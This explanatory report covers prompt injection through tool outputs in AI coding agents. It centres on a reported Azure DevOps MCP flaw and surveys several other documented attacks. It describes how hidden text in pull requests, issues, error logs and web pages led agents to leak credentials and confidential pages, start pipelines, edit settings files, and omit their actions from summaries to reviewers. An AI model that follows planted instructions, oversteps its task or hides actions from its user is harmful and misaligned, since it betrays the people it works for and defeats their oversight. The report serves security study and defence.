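# Prompt injection through tool outputs in AI coding assistants

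## How other people's text reaches a coding agent

Prompt injection through tool outputs is a security weakness of AI systems that write software. These systems fetch outside text as they work, and the language model may follow any instructions a stranger has put in that text as though the user had typed them. The text can come from a bug report, a wiki page or an error log. In the Azure DevOps flaw of July 2026, it came from a pull request, which is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review.

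A coding agent, such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot, is a language model that reads and changes software projects by calling tools. The tools are ordinary functions that do things like read a file, run a shell command, or fetch a web page. The model can only produce text, so it cannot run these functions itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments. The program around the model runs the function and adds the result, called the tool output, to the model's context. The context is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output, and it is the model's only source of information apart from what it learned in training.

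Many tools reach the agent over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to other software. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the official specification, defines a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the developer uses, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code); it holds the conversation and passes it to the model. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, on the developer's machine or over the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages with that server alone. By design, no server can read the whole conversation or see into another server. But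 the host collects all the servers' outputs in one context, so text from one server can influence how the model uses another server's tools.

### From a request to a tool output

Suppose a developer who has connected VS Code to GitHub's MCP server pastes a link and types "review this pull request". VS Code has already sent the server a `tools/list` request, and the server has returned a name, description and input format for each tool it offers. VS Code combines these definitions with the developer's message, a system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model) and material from the open project, then sends everything to the model.

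The model's likely response is a call to a tool that reads pull requests. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client forwards it as a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, here the repository and the number of the pull request. The server then makes a request of its own to GitHub's API, the interface that GitHub provides for programs, usually with an access token that belongs to the developer. GitHub returns the pull request as JSON, a text format made of named fields, and the server packs that into a result for the client. With the sample title and description from GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests*, the result might look like this, much shortened:

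```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "{\"title\": \"Amazing new feature\", \"user\": {\"login\": \"octocat\"}, \"body\": \"Please pull these awesome changes in!\"}"
  }],
  "isError": false
}
```

VS Code adds the tool's result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* shows this traffic, which a security tester captured while asking about an issue (a bug report or request in a project's list). Text from a pull request reaches the model the same way. The captured conversation has four messages, each labeled with a role. The `system` message contains the vendor's instructions, the `user` message contains the question, the `assistant` message contains the model's tool call, and the `tool` message contains the JSON from the server. The model can then answer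 or call more tools, for example to fetch the changed code or the discussion, and each round adds more text to the context.

At the time of that article, VS Code asked for confirmation before running a tool from an MCP server, unless the user had switched on auto-approve, which lets the agent run tools without asking. The confirmation gives less protection here than it appears to, because the user approves only the call, a harmless request to read something, before the text has arrived.

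Some newer designs keep much of the outside text out of the model's context. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write a single program to call all the tools they need. The program runs in a separate environment, and only its final result enters the context. Outside text can still get in through that result, or through the error details the model receives when the program fails and it tries again.

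### Who can write into the output

Most of GitHub's sample response is identifiers and web addresses that GitHub generates, but it also contains free text. On a public repository, outsiders can fill in at least the following free-text fields.

| Text | Who can write it | When the agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title and body | Anyone with a GitHub account | When it reads or sorts issues |
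| Pull request title and description | Any contributor | When it reviews the change |
| Comments | Anyone who can see the repository | When it fetches the discussion |
| Branch name, and the description of the contributor's own copy of the repository | The contributor | With the pull request's JSON |
| Build logs and error logs | Whoever wrote the code that ran, or sent the input that the program recorded | When it investigates a failure |
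| Profile text, such as a display name or biography | The account's owner | When it looks up an author |

Logs can contain text written by outsiders, which is easy to overlook because developers tend to think of logs as written by the machine. When a web service records a failed request, it often includes the address or form text that the visitor sent. Felendler and colleagues count error messages, along with tool outputs, among the inputs that an attacker may control.

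The protocol does little to track authorship. A server can annotate content with its intended audience, priority and last-modified time, but none of these annotations records who wrote it. GitHub's JSON does include the login name of whoever opened the pull request, but only as another string in the same text.

### The page and its source

GitHub stores descriptions and comments as Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting such as headings and links. A browser displays the rendered page, while a program that queries the API gets the raw Markdown unless it requests a text-only or HTML version. The rendered page and the raw Markdown can differ in content.

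In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) list ways that text can be in a document's source but not visible on the rendered page. The most common is the HTML comment, a note in the source that browsers don't display. Project templates often use comments to tell contributors what to write where, and most hidden text on GitHub is of this harmless kind. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, also includes invisible characters, and one set of them can spell out a whole message in the ordinary Latin alphabet. Mathematical notation can be set in the same colour as the background. Styling rules can also hide text; github.com strips them out, but package registries and the previews in some code editors apply them to the same file. When a pull request contains hidden text, an agent that fetches it through the API reads text that a maintainer viewing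 it in a browser doesn't see.

Hiding an instruction keeps people from noticing it but isn't necessary to influence the model. A visible instruction can steer an agent just as well if the maintainer has delegated the reading to it, which is largely the purpose of asking an agent for a review.

### Why the model has no firm line between instructions and data

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a name, and a carelessly built website passes them to its database as part of its own command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent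 fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens before it, and it has no separate parts for executing instructions and storing data.

This also makes it hard to know how to meet the MCP specification's requirement that servers "sanitize tool outputs". On a web page, sanitising can mean neutralising the characters that a browser would treat as code, but an English sentence that gives an order has no such characters.

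Role labels separate the four messages in VS Code's request, but GitHub explains that the backend combines them into a single text prompt. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that, in agents generally, tool output enters the same stream of tokens as the system prompt and the markers that separate the roles, so a malicious output can imitate those markers. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user and to treat tool output only as information, but this learned behavior may not hold.

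In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far four openly available models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, rely on role labels. They wrapped passages of neutral web text in every role label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then labelled user messages from real conversations as tool output. If the models relied on the label, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output with near certainty. Instead it gave `user` a probability of 76 to 88 percent and `tool` never more than 20, apparently because the models were going by how the text sounded.

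The same measurement predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the planted command worked 2 percent of the time when the classifier rated it least like user text, and 70 percent of the time when the classifier rated it most like user text. It is not known whether the largest commercial models work this way, but the result fits what GitHub's tester saw in 2025, when correctly labelled tool outputs led GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 away from the user's question.

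The fact that planted instructions can reach an agent does not mean they usually work. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, reports that in a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, where automatic checks replace most of the user's approvals. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that such checks could stop an attack through a malicious software package. A test also covers only the attacks included in it, so it cannot give the guarantee of a parameterised query, which holds against inputs that nobody has thought of. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text with delimiters or similar signs, can make injection harder but does not give that guarantee either. Delimiters and labels "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle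 and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

### Whose authority the agent uses

The general name for the attack is indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content that a model later reads while doing a task for someone else. The attacker never interacts with the model directly, unlike in jailbreaking, where the user tries to get the model to break its own rules.

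An injected tool output arrives after the agent has called a tool, and the tool may be working as intended. A poisoned tool description comes from whoever controls the MCP server and enters the context with the response to `tools/list`, before the model has called anything, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* demonstrated. A malicious configuration file, such as a file of rules for agents, is in the repository itself and takes effect when the agent or the editor loads it as settings. A developer who installs only trustworthy servers avoids poisoned descriptions but is still exposed to injected outputs. Dropping MCP would not help either, because the danger exists wherever a model with tools processes untrusted text, as Willison (2025) notes in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*.

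How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. A stranger who opens an issue cannot read a project's secrets or change its code, but the maintainers' agent often can. Nakibly and Babo point to agents that start up when any account files an issue and that hold a token with write access, a shell or the secrets of an automated workflow. They contrast this with the README, a project's introductory file, which maintainers write and visitors' agents read. An attack through the README would require maintainers willing to harm their own users. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", arguing that one can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only limit the damage from a language model.

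Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out (exfiltration). Even a web request for an image can send data out. Developers may create this combination unknowingly by connecting several servers, but one can be enough. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison observed that GitHub's own MCP server had all three elements. It could read public issues that anyone might have filed, read the user's private repositories, and open pull requests that the public could see. The developer who typed "review this pull request" may be in the same position. A stranger wrote the description, the token may open private repositories, and if the agent posts its review on a public pull request, the stranger can read it.

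The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send anything out can still do damage with its other permissions. GitHub's tester planted text in an issue, which led the agent in VS Code to rewrite a settings file. The changed setting started a program on the developer's machine before the developer could review the edit. VS Code has since stopped the agent from editing files outside the open project.

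## The Azure DevOps pull request flaw of July 2026

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for running software projects. A company's account, called an organization, contains projects, which can have code repositories, a wiki, work items (tasks and bug reports) and pipelines (automated jobs that build, test and release software). On July 21, 2026, the security company Manifold Security described an attack that lets a contributor to one project obtain a confidential page from another project they can't access. The contributor hides instructions in a pull request and waits for a colleague who can access the second project to have a coding agent review it. The agent follows the instructions and uses the colleague's access to retrieve the page.

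### The server and its permissions

Microsoft released its Azure DevOps MCP server as a preview in June 2025. The server runs on the developer's machine. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps MCP Server, Public Preview* (2025) says it lets GitHub Copilot work with pull requests, work items, test plans, builds, releases and wiki pages. Other agents can use it too. Microsoft added a hosted version in March 2026, but Manifold tested the local one, connecting it with a personal access token, a password-like string that a developer creates for a program to use. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps MCP Server April Update* (2026) had introduced that option three months earlier.

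The server acts with the developer's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, users of the hosted version must be members of the project and have access to whatever the agent queries. This prevents an agent from showing developers pages they couldn't open themselves. But when the agent requests a wiki page, Azure DevOps checks whether the reviewer may read it and can't detect that a contributor's text prompted the request.

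The general risk was already known. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the British environment ministry that was online by June 2026, lists hidden instructions in a bug report or work item among the server's risks, along with the confused deputy problem. It also credits the server with two protections that would not have stopped Manifold's attack. The first is local execution, which is supposed to keep data inside the organization's own environment, but the attack only had to move the page to a project within it that the attacker could read. The second is a check that the arguments of each tool call have the right types, which the injected calls would have passed because they were ordinary, well-formed calls.

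### The gap in the code

Microsoft had built a guardrail against this kind of attack before Manifold reported it. As The Hacker News reports, Manifold read the server's source code and found a shared helper function, `createExternalContentResponse`, which Microsoft had added in PR #1062, a pull request to the server's own repository. The helper applies spotlighting by wrapping outside text in delimiters. The tools that return wiki pages and build logs pass their output through it, but `repo_get_pull_request_by_id`, which fetches a pull request, does not. Much simplified, the three paths look like this:

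```text
wiki page      ->  createExternalContentResponse  ->  agent
build log      ->  createExternalContentResponse  ->  agent
pull request   ------------------------------------>  agent
```

The Hacker News checked the current source code on July 21 and found that the third path was still not covered. Microsoft had acknowledged the report by then but had not released a fix. It has since consolidated the local server's tools, so the function may now have a different name.

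Microsoft's reply to The Hacker News gave no reason for the omission, but the structure of the data may explain it. A wiki page or a build log is one long block of text, and a developer looking for untrusted content would think of it early. A pull request is a record with an identifier, a status, branch names and dates, and the description is just one of its fields. Glama's *repo_get_pull_request_by_id* documents a tool of the same name on an independent server, which fetches the record from Azure DevOps and returns it as JSON. Microsoft's project description for its own server, reproduced in mcp.directory's *Azure DevOps*, calls it a "thin abstraction layer over the REST APIs". The obvious code for this tool in a thin layer would return the whole record unchanged, including whatever the contributor typed.

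### The demonstration

Manifold reproduced the attack with two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI. It ran a local build of version 2.7.0 of the server and set the agents to auto-approve.

The attacker in this scenario contributes to a single project and opens a normal-looking pull request. Its description contains an HTML comment that the Azure DevOps web page doesn't display but the API returns word for word. Secure.com's *Invisible Ink* (2026), a security vendor's retelling of the research, names the researcher as Francisco Rosales and reports that the comment told the agent to approve the pull request, start the production release pipeline in a project called Payments, open a wiki page containing production secrets, post the contents as a comment on the pull request, and leave all of this out of the summary for the reviewer.

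The reviewer then asked the agent to review the pull request and did nothing else. The table shows where the data went from there and what rights each person had at each step.

| Step | Who wanted it | What the attacker may do | What the reviewer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker opens the pull request | Attacker | Contribute to this project | Review the change |
| The agent fetches the description | Reviewer | Read it | Read it |
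| The agent starts a pipeline in another project | Attacker | Nothing in that project | Run the pipeline |
| The agent reads a confidential wiki page | Attacker | Nothing; the page is closed to the attacker | Read the page |
| The agent posts the page's text as a comment | Attacker | Comment here, but without having the text | Comment here |
| The attacker reads the comment | Attacker | Read it | Read it |

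The reviewer had permission to make every call the agent made, so Azure DevOps had no reason to refuse any of them. The researchers said the problem was in "the sequence and intent", which a permission check on a single call doesn't cover.

The theft didn't require the pipeline run, because the agent could have gone straight to the wiki. The run shows that the attacker could also do a second kind of harm by triggering actions in a project that was off limits, in this case a production release. Manifold says the borrowed access also extends to source code, secrets and work items.

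It is less clear whether the approval went through. *Invisible Ink* reports that the agent followed all the instructions, but the sequence of calls in The Hacker News begins with the pipeline and includes no approval. If the approval went through, the attacker also obtained a senior colleague's sign-off on the attacker's own code, which many teams require before merging a change.

The agent read the attacker's description and the confidential wiki page the attacker wanted to steal. By Manifold's reading of the code, spotlighting covered the wiki page but not the description. Spotlighting uses delimiters to mark text as data, which is meant to stop the agent from following instructions in it. This did not protect the wiki page, because the agent could still copy its contents.

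### Four conditions

The attack works only if four things are true at once:

1. The attacker can write the text of a pull request.
2. Someone's workflow gives that text to an agent.
3. The reviewer has access that the attacker lacks.
4. The agent may run tools without asking.

The first condition, which Microsoft pointed out, is that the attacker must already have write access to a project. On a public GitHub repository, by contrast, any account holder can open an issue. The likely attackers are therefore a contractor, a disgruntled employee, or an outsider who has taken over the account of someone with modest rights. This is a real restriction, but companies divide their work into projects with separate permissions partly to limit what such people can do.

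The second and third conditions are common. Manifold calls the gap in access normal, since reviewers are often more senior than the people whose code they review. AI review is also becoming a routine part of Azure DevOps. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Blog* announced in November 2026 that Copilot Code Review for Azure Repos was generally available, though Manifold's result concerns the MCP server and does not apply to that product.

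How much the finding matters in practice depends mostly on the fourth. With confirmations switched on, the reviewer would have been asked to approve running a production pipeline in Payments while reviewing a change to something else. The confirmation for fetching the pull request would look normal, but each later one would describe an action that makes no sense for a code review. An attentive reviewer would probably refuse the first of these, but one who had already approved twenty harmless calls that morning might approve it.

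Some teams also start reviews automatically, which removes the person who would be asked. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, notes that the hidden instructions can then take effect without any human interaction. In that case, the permissions that matter are those of the account running the automation. If that account can reach many projects, the third condition holds for every contributor, however senior.

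### Why the reviewer doesn't see it

Microsoft advised customers to "review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them." A reviewer who followed this advice would have seen an ordinary code change and description, because the instructions were in the raw Markdown and the web page didn't display them. The reviewer would have had no reason to check the raw Markdown.

The agent's summary is the reviewer's other source of information, but the hidden comment that redirected the agent also contained instructions on what to leave out of that summary. This undermines the common habit of letting an agent run and then checking its report.

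The attack leaves traces that the attacker can't easily remove. The attacker receives the stolen text through a comment on the pull request, where anyone reading the discussion can see it. The agent's log of tool calls also shows a pipeline run and a wiki read in a different project, neither of which belongs in a code review. The Hacker News recommends searching for these signs, but by the time they appear, the attacker may have already read the wiki page. Scanning pull request descriptions for HTML comments beforehand would catch instructions hidden this way, but it would also flag harmless comments in project templates and miss instructions written in plain view.

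### Why coverage stays incomplete

The helper protects a tool's output only if the tool's developer remembers to call it. If the developer forgets, the tool still returns the right data and passes its tests, and agents still produce good reviews. The Hacker News describes a missing wrapper as nearly invisible from outside, which is true for customers who only use the server. But the source code is public, so an attacker can do what Manifold did and look for functions that return outside text without calling the helper, and the attacker needs to find only one.

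The documentation for *Azure DevOps MCP Server (Safe Fork)*, a modified copy of version 2.7.0 maintained by the software company Liventus, lists more than fifteen tools that can return text written by other people. Besides the pull request itself, an agent can fetch its comment threads, the contents of files, work items with their comments, revisions and attachments, and several kinds of search results. Neither The Hacker News nor Underhill reports which of these pass through Microsoft's helper. The same text can also reach the agent through more than one tool. For example, a wiki page may come from the wiki tool or from a wiki search, so wrapping the output of the first does not ensure that the output of the second is wrapped.

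The list of tools also keeps changing. In April 2026 Microsoft began merging related tools, starting with the wiki, where one tool with four actions replaced five. Having fewer tools should make an audit easier, but each action in a merged tool can still build its result differently. A developer who rewrites a function can also drop a wrapper as easily as forget to add one.

The obvious fix is to reverse the default and have the server pass every result through one function that marks it as untrusted. Developers would then have to explicitly exempt text that needed no marking, and anything they overlooked would still be marked. However, a pull request record mixes the attacker's words with identifiers and status values that the agent needs. Marking the whole record tells the model less than marking only the description, but marking only some fields would again require developers to know which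 fields of each tool's output an outsider can fill in.

Liventus's copy also shows how a sensible safety rule can miss this attack. The company removed tools that could make irreversible changes and kept those that read data or make changes a user can undo. The remaining tools can vote on a pull request, start a pipeline, read a wiki page and post a comment, which is everything Manifold's attack chain requires. A user can delete a comment, but that doesn't undo the leak once the attacker has read it. Giving the agent fewer tools and narrower permissions for each task would address this more directly.

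### What one demonstration leaves open

Manifold showed that the attack can work, which is enough to establish a flaw. The published accounts don't give the number of attempts or name the language models inside the two agents, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate from them. The choice of model could matter a great deal. Every attack on recent Claude models failed in the test that Willison reported, but that test used Claude Code's auto mode with its automatic checks, whereas Manifold's setup had no approval prompt before each call. Both results can therefore be right.

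Nobody has reported testing the hosted server either. Manifold told The Hacker News that the cause lies "in the server's code, not the transport", which would expose both versions if they share that code. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server (public preview)* (2026) says the hosted version supports the same core scenarios, but the two servers could still process the text differently. Whether the hosted server is vulnerable became more important on August 5, when Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) recommended that customers use it whenever possible. Claude Code could not yet connect to the hosted server, so Claude Code users remained on the local version that Manifold had tested.

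As of July 21, no public report described anyone using the technique outside Manifold's own tests. This is only weak evidence that nobody had, because the traces would be in companies' private logs, where each call looks like an authorised action by a trusted employee.

The most important open question is whether the missing wrapper let the attack succeed. Researchers could test this fairly simply by passing the description through `createExternalContentResponse`, keeping everything else the same, and running the attack again many times. They could also plant the same instructions in a wiki page, which the helper already covers. The accounts of Manifold's work describe no such comparison. They establish that Microsoft left one path without the wrapper and that an attack along that path succeeded. Spotlighting does not guarantee protection, so the same attack might also have succeeded with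 the wrapper in place.

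## Other reported attacks, 2025 and 2026

Manifold's attacker needed write access to one of the victim company's projects. Other researchers have published attacks that require less, in some cases only a GitHub account or a web page that a developer's agent will read. The five described here date from May 2025 to July 2026. In some, a developer asks the agent to start work, as in the Azure DevOps attack, while in others the attacker starts the agent by opening an issue or a pull request.

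### When a developer starts the agent

Invariant Labs, a security firm in Zurich, published the earliest of the five attacks in May 2025. It prompted Willison's remark that GitHub's own MCP server had all three elements of the lethal trifecta. The firm's researchers, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, used a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one that contained a Pac-Man game. They planted an issue on the public repository, where anyone could file one. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app with GitHub's MCP server connected, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories and published it in a new pull request on the public one, including the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

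Unlike the Azure DevOps attack, this one involved no missing wrapper, and Invariant says the server's code is not at fault. The owner only asked an ordinary question and let the calls run. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant argues that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though it gives no figure.

DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* calls the example contrived, because the planted issue openly asked for private information and urged the agent to publish whatever it found. Invariant also describes its injections as fairly simple. Their success suggests that an attacker would have needed little skill. But the result is for a model from spring 2025, and the newer Claude models resisted every attempt in the test that Willison reported.

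In *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026), Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, described an attack that uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses Sentry has to report errors from its visitors' browsers, so its public code contains a key, called a DSN, that lets the holder submit errors but not read them. An attacker can use this key to submit an invented error with text that resembles Sentry's own advice on how to fix it. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the open Sentry errors, the agent receives the invented one through Sentry's MCP server, follows the advice and runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. The code can then read cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories, and it sends them to the attacker's server.

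Tenet calls this "agentjacking". *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it worked on agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The attacker needs no account with the victim's company or on GitHub. The developer also has less information about the source than with a public issue, which shows the name of the account that filed it. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

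Two months later Tenet extended the idea to other logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, Cloudflare's firewall logs blocked requests word for word, so a blocked attacker still gets text into the log. When an analyst asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent followed that text and changed the company's DNS records, which direct web traffic and email to the right servers. The changed records would send that traffic to the attacker, so the agent didn't have to send out any data. In a variant with Sentry, the service's own AI, Seer, read the fake report and presented the fix in it as its own conclusion, which a coding agent then trusted. Spotlighting the original report would not have been enough, because the coding agent was reading Seer's version.

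The last attack of this kind targeted Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes work by the security company Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem Security. They built a web page that looked like ordinary programming documentation but contained text too small and pale for a person to see. A developer asked Kiro to fetch the page and approved the fetch. Kiro read the hidden text and added an entry to the file that lists its MCP servers. Each entry includes the command that starts the server, and Kiro runs that command when the file changes. The researchers' program then started on the developer's machine and reported the computer's name, the user's name and the operating system every ten seconds. In the demonstration it reported to the same machine, but a real attacker could have used an outside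 server and run anything the developer could run.

As with the confirmations in VS Code, the developer's approval came before the hostile text arrived. Kiro did not ask for approval before writing to the file. It sometimes warned that the list of servers had changed and asked for approval, but it loaded the new list whatever the developer answered.

The developer's request made the attack easier. The developer told Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions", so acting on the page's text was part of the task. Fishbein suggests that a request to summarise documentation would also be enough, but gives no separate result for one. Fishbein also notes that Kiro may summarise the page and ignore the hidden text. In Intezer's tests, the attack worked within one or two attempts.

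Kiro had been open to a similar attack before. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes how a researcher got the agent to add a malicious server to an MCP settings file on the day AWS released the product, in July 2025. AWS fixed that version within three weeks, but Fishbein and Segal reported an unprotected settings file the following February. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) covered a related weakness that let Kiro write to other files that cause commands to run. GitHub's tester had used a settings file in VS Code in the same way. A developer who looks only at an agent's list of tools would miss this danger, because the list doesn't show that permission to edit files can also let the agent start programs.

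### When an event starts the agent

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running automated jobs. A project's maintainers write a workflow, a file that says which events start which jobs, and GitHub runs each job on a machine called a runner, which is usually temporary. The runner may receive secrets the maintainers have stored, such as a repository token or an API key for a language model. Some maintainers now have a workflow start a CI agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request, to sort the issue or review the change. An outsider who opens one therefore both starts the agent and supplies the text it reads.

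Aonan Guan, a security engineer, published an attack on three such agents in April 2026, with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Guan named it "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" channels through which attackers direct hijacked computers. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, gives the route for each:

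- **Claude Code Security Review**, Anthropic's agent for checking pull requests, received the title of a pull request as part of its prompt. It followed the instructions there, collected the workflow's credentials and posted them on the pull request as a security finding. They also appeared in the job's log, where fewer people would notice them.
- **Gemini CLI Action**, Google's agent for routine work on a repository, read instructions in an issue and its comments. It published its own API key in a comment on the issue.
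- **GitHub Copilot's coding agent** read instructions in an HTML comment inside an issue. It put four credentials in a file and submitted the file in a pull request.

Only the Copilot attack needs a victim to act. A maintainer has to assign the issue to Copilot, but the request looks harmless. Copilot had more protection than the other two agents. GitHub kept secrets out of the commands the agent ran, scanned its changes for credentials before accepting them, and limited which servers it could contact. Guan got past all three protections. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub each confirmed the findings.

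Using one of these agents doesn't necessarily expose a project. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from an outsider's fork, so the attack through a pull request's title works only if maintainers have given those workflows access to secrets. Guan says that some repositories do this but doesn't say how many.

Guan and the Johns Hopkins group followed the post with an academic paper. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct triggering, where the outsider's own action starts the agent, from indirect triggering, where an authorised person has to start it. A project can require indirect triggering as a safeguard, but the paper gives two reasons why this may fail. The outsider can hide the instructions, as in the Copilot attack, or show the maintainer a harmless text and change it between the maintainer's approval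 and the agent's fetching it. Reading every character of the raw Markdown doesn't prevent the second attack unless the workflow gives the agent the same version that the reviewer read.

In June 2026, Microsoft's Threat Intelligence team reported a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action, Anthropic's general-purpose product for running Claude Code in a workflow. An attacker could place instructions in an issue, a pull request description or a comment. Anthropic had anticipated such attacks and supported running the agent's shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the workflow's secrets. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, and the agent used it to obtain the project's Anthropic API key. As with the Azure DevOps server, the developers had built a protection that one tool bypassed. A project that disabled the shell and allowed only file reading would still have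 left the unsandboxed tool available.

The team tested the attack in a lab, on its own workflow, which accepted requests from users without write access. Allowing such requests automatically activates Anthropic's extra protection, so the attack succeeded with that protection on. It also got past the model's tendency not to reveal credentials and GitHub's secret scanner. Depending on the workflow, the agent might send the key to an outside server, post it in a comment or print it in the log. A public repository's workflow file is also public, so an attacker can check beforehand which of these options is available.

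Other researchers kept finding flaws in the same product. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security obtained secrets from Anthropic's own repository several times, and also found flaws in Google's and OpenAI's coding agents. Meged argues that prompt injection only delivers the attack, and that the real flaw is how the surrounding program combines its decisions. The program approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the output because that is the default. Each decision is reasonable on its own. Manifold made much the same point about the Azure DevOps attack.

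### How the attacks differ

The table compares the five attacks with the one on Azure DevOps. Comment and Control has two rows because only the Copilot version needs a person to act.

| Attack | Entry field | Agent's authority | Way out for the data | Human action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | Public issue | The user's access to private repositories | Public pull request | User asks about open issues and lets the calls run |
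| Comment and Control on Claude and Gemini, April 2026 | Pull request title; issue and its comments | The workflow's secrets | Comment or job log | None |
| Comment and Control on Copilot, April 2026 | Hidden text in an issue | The workflow's secrets | File in a pull request | Maintainer assigns the issue |
| Agentjacking, June 2026 | Error report sent to Sentry | The developer's rights on their own machine | Attacker's server | Developer asks the agent to fix errors |
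| Claude Code GitHub Action, June 2026 | Issue, pull request or comment | The workflow's secrets | Comment, job log or outside server | None, if the workflow accepts outsiders |
| Kiro, July 2026 | Hidden text on a web page | The developer's rights on their own machine | Outside server | Developer asks for the page and approves the fetch |
| Azure DevOps, July 2026 | Hidden text in a pull request description | The reviewer's access to other projects | Comment on the pull request | Reviewer asks for a review, with auto-approve on |

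An attacker who can start the agent chooses when to attack and can see the result, often within minutes, instead of waiting for a developer to make the right request and perhaps never learning whether one did. The attacker can also retry, so a low success rate matters less. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts on a public repository leave odd issues behind, but a project that hands its issues to an agent may have nobody reading them.

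Code that an attacker runs on a developer's machine can reach whatever the developer can, which may include credentials for several employers or projects. A GitHub Actions runner usually holds only what the workflow needs, and GitHub discards the runner after the job, but stolen keys keep working until someone revokes them. Some of these keys belong to the whole project, so one successful attack through an issue can affect everyone who uses the project's software.

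Which defences can help depends on how the stolen data leaves. A rule that blocks unfamiliar addresses may stop data from being sent to an outside server, although in the Sentry and Kiro attacks the hostile program would still be running on the developer's machine. Such a rule does little when the agent publishes the data on GitHub or Azure DevOps, where it needs to write to do its job. In that case the attacker also does not need to run a server, but the maintainers might find the stolen text, a risk in the Azure DevOps attack. Blocking both routes may not be enough. Meged told Help Net Security that the last of the attacks on Anthropic's repository involved no outgoing connection to an attacker, no writes and no logs.

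### What case reports can and cannot show

Each of these attacks requires several steps to work, and a theoretical argument could be wrong about any of them. The server might strip the planted text, the model might not act on it, or a permission check might block the call. A successful demonstration on a real product shows that all the steps work together. It can also refute a specific claim about safety. Before the reports on Copilot and Kiro, a user could reasonably have believed that three layers of protection would prevent credentials from leaking, or that answering "no" to a warning would have an effect.

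A single success is little evidence of how often an attack works. Researchers usually adjust the planted text until the agent follows it, then publish that version. Intezer's "one or two attempts" describes the finished attack and leaves out the work of developing it. Tenet's success rates are hard to interpret. Muncaster and The Next Web both report that agentjacking succeeded 85 percent of the time, but neither gives the number of attempts or a separate figure for each agent. For the Cloudflare attack, Tenet reported nine successes in ten against Claude Code. If that means ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate between about 55 percent and almost 100 percent.

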